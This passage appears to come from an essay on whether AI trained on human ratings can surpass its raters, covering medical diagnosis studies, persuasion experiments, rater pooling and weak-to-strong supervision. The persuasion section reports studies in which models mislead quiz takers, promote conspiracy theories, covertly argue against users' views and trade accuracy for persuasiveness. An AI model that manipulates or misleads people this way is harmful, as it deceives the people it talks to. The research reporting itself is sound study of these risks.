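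Blinded ratings by physicians remove the model grader, but a physician can still miss a mistake in a thorough, well-organized answer. Using cases with a known diagnosis reduces this problem further. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinical experts was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes the study as peer-reviewed and notes that it took place in a controlled simulation.

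Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, used more ordinary cases. Eight physicians, five specialists and three still in training, conducted simulated primary-care consultations in Polish, deciding what to ask before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Five AI systems, including one called Doctorina made by the company that ran the study, worked through the same 150 invented cases.

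| | First diagnosis matched the main reference diagnosis | Matched the main or an alternative reference diagnosis | Treatment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 82.0% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 61.2 |

The company had an interest in Doctorina doing well but no obvious interest in favoring other companies' models, which also beat the physicians at naming the main diagnosis. But the physicians did better than GPT-5.6 and Gemini on the looser measure, so some of their "wrong" diagnoses were reasonable alternatives. Other physicians rated the treatment plans and judged 26% of the human plans poor or very poor, compared with 5% of Claude's. Raters reviewed the four general-purpose models in a separate round from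 Doctorina and the physicians, so comparisons between the rounds are less reliable.

Earlier evidence was less favorable to AI. Nkansah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but found that AI performed worse than expert physicians. The meta-analysis rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They also cite a randomized trial in which a model diagnosed well on its own, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their reasoning scores.

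Physicians still disagree about how far such studies apply to real care. In September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that AI working alone will probably do better at cognitive medical work than doctors, even doctors who use AI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they cited were simulations rather than blinded trials. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), he also cited a *Nature* article that found most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. A model can answer a physician's well-written question excellently but still fail a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

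### Who taught the medical models?

These studies can't show that preference training made the models better than their raters, even if the models do give better medical advice than physicians. The physicians in the studies were not the raters, and much of the models' ability may come from pretraining. A medical version of the CriticGPT experiment would test a model against the physicians who had trained it, on cases with planted errors or confirmed diagnoses.

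Developers have begun to train models directly on rubric scores. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects in which this raised HealthBench scores, but also work in which it made answers more complete and less factual. Such answers could still score higher on a test that awards points for completeness and misses most wrong doses.

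## Do they persuade better than people can?

In recent text-based experiments, AI models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But the researchers had only prompted those models to persuade. An earlier study used listeners' reactions to make models more persuasive, but didn't compare them with human persuaders.

### The listener's response is the measure

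A listener can show how persuasive an argument is without knowing how to persuade anyone, because an argument is persuasive only if it changes her opinion. She states her opinion before and after a conversation, and the difference is the score. She doesn't even need to know why she changed her mind. By contrast, a physician who rates a medical answer can miss a wrong dose.

The information version of the ceiling argument, which concerns what raters never notice, therefore barely applies to persuasion. Persuasive phrasing changes people's opinions by definition, and the change shows up in their answers even if they don't notice what caused it. In the chain Y* → S → Θ, the truth Y* is now the change in opinion and the signal S is a report of that change, so little information is lost along the way.

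Most errors that raters share also stop being errors when the task is persuasion. Suppose most people trust a confident tone more than they should. This tendency biases people who rate medical answers, but a model that learns it becomes more persuasive because its audience shares it.

Random errors remain, and they can be large. Suppose individual shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one argument moves people 2 points further on average than another. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 3 points with 100 listeners per argument, but less than 0.3 points with 10,000, which is small enough to identify the better argument.

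The measure still has weaknesses, because listeners may report a change of mind to please the researchers, or may change their minds but revert within a month. A model trained on such reports learns to shift stated opinions in the short term.

This also differs somewhat from ordinary preference training, because nobody picks the better of two outputs. It is closer to Silver and Sutton's example of the person who has eaten the cake. If researchers asked listeners which of two arguments was more persuasive, they would be relying on the listeners' judgment, which could be wrong.

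### Training on changed minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They report 76,977 British participants across three experiments, though Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

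The researchers trained two open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no detectable effect on how persuasive the models were. They also trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This made the Llama models considerably more persuasive.

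| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| Reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
| Model tailors its arguments to the listener | 0.43 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

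The reward model raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much pretraining compute. But a prompt that asked for facts and evidence helped about as much, without any training.

The reward model improved commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose between. That would narrow the generation-verification gap.

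The largest difference came from training that the researchers didn't control. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers treat the two as the same size. OpenAI had changed the training after pretraining, but it hasn't disclosed enough to show whether raters' preferences caused the increase.

Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

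The false claims were probably a side effect, since telling the larger Llama model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims seemed to matter instead, as each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims per conversation that the reward model added would explain only about a third of a point of its 2.32-point gain, so it had probably learned to recognize other persuasive features as well.

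### Debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) directly compared AI models with people in experiments with 6,923 listeners. Each listener chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
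|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters and canvassers were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

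Even the most persuasive person moved opinions by only an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models. The statistical method pulls individual estimates toward the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, fewer people significantly outperformed the models than would be expected by chance.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

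The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to about the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, while a debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The models' advantage therefore came mostly from how much they could say in the time, and their arguments were not clearly better word for word. The rules may also have slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

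In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. A donation is harder to fake than a stated opinion, but giving away part of a small bonus is still an easy decision.

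Most of the effects on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Which systems learned from listeners?

| Systems | Use of listeners' reactions | Human persuaders for comparison |
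|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, two sizes (2025) | Imitation of persuasive conversations, a reward model, or both | None |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (2025) | A reward model picked the replies | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | Prompting only | Online workers, debaters and canvassers |

The 2026 models had gone through their developers' usual training, but the researchers did not train them to persuade. Listeners' reactions still helped indirectly, because the researchers chose the prompt for the policy conversations based on what had worked best in 2025.

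A rough comparison between the two studies suggests that training on listeners' reactions can make a model more persuasive than those listeners. The listeners in both studies came from the recruitment site Prolific, as did the 132 ordinary workers who tried to persuade people in 2026. Those workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, while the small Llama model with the reward model moved them by about 9. However, the Llama model already moved opinions by about 6 points without the reward model, and the studies used different issues and prompts. A proper test would have the listeners who supplied the training data compete against the model at persuasion, before and after training.

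### Outside the laboratory

A chatbot has fewer chances to persuade people in everyday use than in a paid conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

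The study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. A friend who slipped in an argument whenever the policy came up might also have had little effect. The study does suggest that results from paid conversations overstate how much a chatbot could change opinions in ordinary use.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which seven models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Some of that advantage may come from the format, since an advertisement can't answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

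Simon argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, so the saving is not dramatic. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that the laboratory results have carried over to the real world. He also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was, on average, only about as persuasive as people, so the clear lead over experts is recent.

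### Moving opinions and being right

A persuader can succeed without being right, just as a model trained for approval can win approval with a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test persuasion toward both correct and incorrect answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers used only prompting to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the same role as the human persuaders.

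Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader promoted more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a person. When that answer was right, they chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a person, and when it was wrong, 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people, perhaps partly because people who hear arguments for the right answer usually choose it anyway. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not.

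Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The truth did have some advantage in a related experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

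In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the persuader's claims were false. Training a reward model only on changes in opinion therefore doesn't teach it to penalize falsehoods that listeners miss. If the goal is to leave people better informed, the information version of the ceiling argument applies again, because changes in opinion don't measure how well informed people are.

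When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against them. Training on listeners' opinions of the arguments might instead have favored the case for the conspiracy theories, since listeners rated it as stronger than the case against when GPT-4o did not have that instruction.

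## How much does pooling many raters add?

The persuasion researchers needed thousands of listeners to detect small differences between arguments. Preference training also combines many people's judgments, and a model fitted to those judgments can be more accurate than any single rater. The gain depends mostly on whether the raters make different mistakes or the same ones.

### Counting votes

Suppose three raters compare the same two outputs, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five raters the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

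Now suppose that all the raters make the same mistake on 20 of every 100 pairs. On the other 80, their errors are independent and each rater is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps each rater's overall accuracy at 70%. The majority is always wrong on the 20 pairs they all get wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%.

| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, same mistake on 20% of pairs |
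|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

With the shared mistake, five raters already achieve 8.7 of the 10 points that pooling could ever add.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a pair is so misleading that each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Raters who are right 70% of the time overall may still face many such pairs.

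### One judgment per pair

Many comparisons in preference training get only one rating, so the reward model pools judgments across similar pairs instead of counting votes on each pair. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of medical answers, only one answer includes a warning about a drug interaction. A different rater judges each pair, and 700 of them prefer the answer with the warning. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the warning a bonus of ln(700/300), or about 0.85 points.

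The reward model then scores the answer with the warning higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 300 where the rater chose the other answer. If the warning makes an answer better, the reward model is right every time, although it learned from people who were right 70% of the time.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe the usual assumption behind pooling ratings, which is that each rating is an unbiased random draw from the preferences of the whole population. They compare it with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But the ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas the assumption about raters concerns only the share of people who prefer an answer. If most people prefer the wrong answer, a reward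 model trained on ratings that meet this assumption will learn to prefer it too.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested how well a model can learn from wrong labels, though in classification rather than preference training. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, giving each image a single label and changing some of the labels to random wrong digits. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the labels were right, 2.29% when half were wrong, and still only 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, the right digit was the most common label for images of that digit, at 20%, while each wrong digit got about 9%.

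But learning from bad labels is very inefficient. Guan and colleagues calculated that a label with a 20% chance of being right carries about 2% as much information as a correct one. So 60,000 of these labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several ratings of each item or one rating of many items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two approaches using labels of the emotions in conversations. It reports that spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and the advantage was clear in 14. In all three datasets, a second extra label on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. The study aimed to predict what a whole panel would say, so the result may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers.

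*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studied actual preference training, using sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries to train reward models. The comparisons with the least agreement produced the least accurate reward model, as expected, since an 11 to 11 split among labelers gives little information about which summary is better. But a mixture of high and low agreement worked better than the comparisons with the most agreement, perhaps because a reward model learns mostly what is obvious from unanimous choices. Accuracy here meant how well each reward model predicted other choices by labelers, so these results can't show whether any of the models judged summaries better than the labelers did.

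### Doctors, chess players and students

Guan and colleagues' main experiment, also on classification, used 126,522 photographs of retinas that doctors had graded on a five-level scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Three retina specialists graded the test images, discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

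A network trained on the doctors' average opinion of each image gave the wrong grade 23.83% of the time. A second network predicted each doctor's grades separately, even for images that doctor had never seen, and averaging its predictions lowered the error to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give each doctor's predicted opinion lowered it further, to 20.58%.

Guan and colleagues did not test the doctors against the network, but the doctors' agreement rate allows a rough comparison. Two doctors disagreed on 44.6% of images, and at least one must be wrong each time, so the average doctor's error rate was at least 22.3%, and higher if both were sometimes wrong on the same image. The best network's error rate is below that minimum. Because the two figures come from different sets of images, this is only suggestive evidence that the network graded more accurately than the typical doctor who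 had trained it, and it can't show whether the network was more accurate than the best doctor.

The chess models in *Transcendence* learned by imitating players, and they beat those players only at a low temperature, a setting at which a model nearly always plays its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from all its possible moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked first from 22.6% to 29.6% for the model trained on players rated up to 1000. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, so much of the benefit probably came from avoiding occasional blunders.

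A low temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does. They add that removing errors this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

In preference training, β in the training objective can have the same effect as temperature. If the starting model in the medical example includes the warning half the time, training with β at 1 raises that to 70%, which only reproduces the split among the raters. With β at 0.1, the trained model includes the warning 99.98% of the time.

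A third experiment, in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 as a judge. The researchers used GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers for preference training. To check its judgment, they had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. Judges could call a tie, so random choices would agree about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time. Each student agreed with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4 only 60% to 63% of the time.

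GPT-4 was therefore closer to the group's opinion than any one student was. This doesn't show that training on such people's ratings made it better, since these students had no part in its training. The group's opinion also isn't always right, but when an expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, the overall results closely matched the students' verdicts, while GPT-4 seemed to underrate one model.

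### Judges who share mistakes

A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. On one task their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

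| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first dataset) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question (second dataset) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 2.0 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

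On the first dataset, all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors. For the first three tasks, though, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had given, so some of the errors the models shared may have been mistakes by the people instead.

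Human raters' errors were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, their errors had a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, so even a very large crowd would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent people. This estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels at random from the pooled answers and didn't follow individual people.

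More accurate judges may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among ten judges based on smaller open models, the correlation was only 0.21.

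Effective votes don't measure accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones, its effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, where the strong judges had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 versions of model judges, worth about 2.6 independent votes, labeled shopping data better together than any one of them did alone. Kohli's panel, however, usually did worse than its best member. A vote is more likely to beat the best judge when that judge is only slightly better than the others.

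### Outvoting the expert

A majority can also outvote the one person who knows the answer. Suppose a pharmacist and eight other raters compare two answers about a rare drug interaction. The pharmacist is right 95% of the time, and the others, who tend to make the same plausible mistake, are right 40% of the time. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right only 39% of the time.

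One remedy is to give reliable raters more weight, as Guan and colleagues did with the doctors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this in preference training by estimating each rater's reliability and adjusting how strongly their choices affect the model. It reports better alignment and more robust models. But a method that infers reliability from agreement among raters could rate the pharmacist as the least reliable member of the panel. One such method lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 70.7% on the first dataset.

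A rater's reliability also depends on the subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, points out that common models give each rater a single reliability score for all contexts. The pharmacist would then have as much influence over comparisons of code as of medical advice.

Carelessness is easier to deal with than misconceptions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as someone who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If 90% of careful raters would prefer one answer, and raters are careful 60% of the time, 74% of the ratings will favor that answer. The coin flips shrink the margin without changing the winner. The researchers propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which can expose coin flipping but not misconceptions, because a rater who always makes the same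 mistake is consistent.

Giving raters better information can help where adding more votes would not. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of having the same people rate answers for a reward model. Giving raters guidelines and notes about each comparison produced a better reward model than showing them only the conversation and the two answers, and also giving them search engines and strong language models produced the best one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already outperform nonexpert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality ratings can improve them further.

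Another remedy is to have people judge only what they know. In a second simulation, Abreu and colleagues gave each artificial expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects, a model that imitated them still got nearly every fact right. In preference training, this would mean sending medical comparisons to pharmacists and code to programmers, or letting raters skip subjects they don't know.

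### Which standards can pooling meet?

Averaging raters' numerical answers always meets Cunningham's weak standard, because the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. The medium standard is the error of the pooled answer, so simple averaging matches it by definition. A reward model can do better by also learning from similar questions, if the raters' errors are mostly random.

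Pooling meets the strong standard only if the raters' shared errors are small, as they were in the original crate guesses, and no rater is much more accurate than the others.

Pooling alone usually can't meet the super-strong standard. When raters choose between two outputs, the best rater on each pair is right whenever any rater is. A majority vote can at most match that accuracy, and it does worse whenever most raters are wrong but at least one is right.

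### Disagreements that are not mistakes

All four standards assume that each question has a right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in preference data and found that most came from factors such as unclear tasks or differences in response style, rather than from noise. If 60 of 100 raters like short answers and 40 like long ones, strong training on their choices can produce a model that almost always gives short answers, which matches the majority's taste but doesn't correct anyone's mistake.

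Whether a developer should pool such ratings depends on their purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide on the public's behalf. A majority vote makes sense when raters provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. When they provide evidence about what a community finds offensive, a developer should keep the percentage who gave each answer, because the split of opinion is the fact being measured. If raters have authority to decide, the method of combining their votes has to be fair as well as accurate.

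In practice, it is hard to tell careless raters from those with unusual values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer could not have screened these raters out in advance. It is not yet known whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

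## Can weak judges improve a stronger model?

Pooling ratings corrects mistakes that differ between raters. A model can sometimes also correct a single supervisor's mistakes, if it has already learned enough about the task to infer what the supervisor intended.

Suppose a ten-year-old sorts film reviews into positive and negative piles but misplaces most of the sarcastic ones. An adult who looks through the piles will soon guess what they stand for, even if nobody tells her. She can then sort new reviews better than the child, including the sarcastic ones. She already understood reviews, and all she learned from the child was which of many possible ways of sorting he had in mind.

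She could also learn to copy the child's mistakes. After enough reviews, she would notice that the child keeps putting the sarcastic ones in the wrong pile, and if her job were to predict the child's choices, she would start putting them there too. The first outcome, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor, is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that this may happen because a pretrained model settles on the simpler rule, "positive or negative", rather than "positive or negative, except when sarcastic".

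### Small models in place of people

In the best-known experiments on this question, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model separately on correct labels to set a ceiling for the student. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

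They measured the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the large model, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

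The model had to answer 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, find the best first move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, a task called reward modeling.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident answers |
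| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Supervision in several small steps |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra practice at predicting chatbot conversations |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. This refutes the strictest form of the ceiling argument, at least when the supervisor is a model.

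The bonus in the first row rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the bonus raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, the bonus hurt slightly.

In chess, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore had the small model train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This chain helped a lot in chess, a little on language questions, and not at all in reward modeling.

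### The reward-modeling result

The students did worst at reward modeling, which is the most important task for preference training because a chatbot is trained to maximize the reward model's score. If a weak supervisor predicted people's choices correctly 60% of the time and the ceiling were 70%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who worked on the project, may have had these results in mind when he voiced the same doubt in 2024.

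It is still unclear why the students did so much worse at this task. A plausible reason is that a language model represents what makes a review positive more clearly than what a particular company's raters like in a chatbot's answer. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without labels showing which answers people had preferred. That raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment would have brought it to between 30% and 40%, but identifying that moment requires the correct labels.

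The correct labels in this task were people's own choices, so the experiment can show that a large model gets closer to its human raters, but not that it surpasses them. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot against any of these reward models, though doing so might have exposed further weaknesses.

### The mistakes a student can't copy

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. When the gap between the two models was large, the reward-modeling students often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. The students in all three tasks agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to learn a supervisor's quirks.

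Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in one setting the student improves by at least as much as it fails to copy:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The errors are average squared distances from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels.

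Suppose the true answers to four questions are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the supervisor answers 13, 19, 29 and 43. The student can only give answers that lie on a straight line, and the line closest to the supervisor's answers gives 11, 21, 31 and 41. The supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the student's is 1. The difference of 4 is exactly the mean squared gap between their answers. The student copies the supervisor's average error of 1, because a line can be 1 too high throughout, but does not copy the rest because no straight line can reproduce it.

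The proof treats each complete set of answers as a point in space. The sets of answers the student can give form a region that contains the truth but not the supervisor's labels. Training takes the student to the point in this region nearest the labels. At that point, the directions to the labels and to the truth are at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise the student could get closer to the labels by moving slightly toward the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

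This result requires some assumptions. The answers must be numbers, with error measured as squared error. The region must be convex, meaning that if the student can give two sets of answers, it can also give any blend of them. That holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The truth must lie inside the region, and there must be enough data for the student to find the nearest point. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, and in their experiments the gain closely matched the misfit. But Burns and colleagues trained with a different measure of error, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their results.

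The assumption about where the truth lies is essential, because disagreeing with a supervisor is a good sign only in a student that can represent the right answers. If the student in the example could only give the same answer to every question, it would choose 26, the average of the labels. Its misfit would be 129, far larger than before, but its error would be 126, compared with the supervisor's 5.

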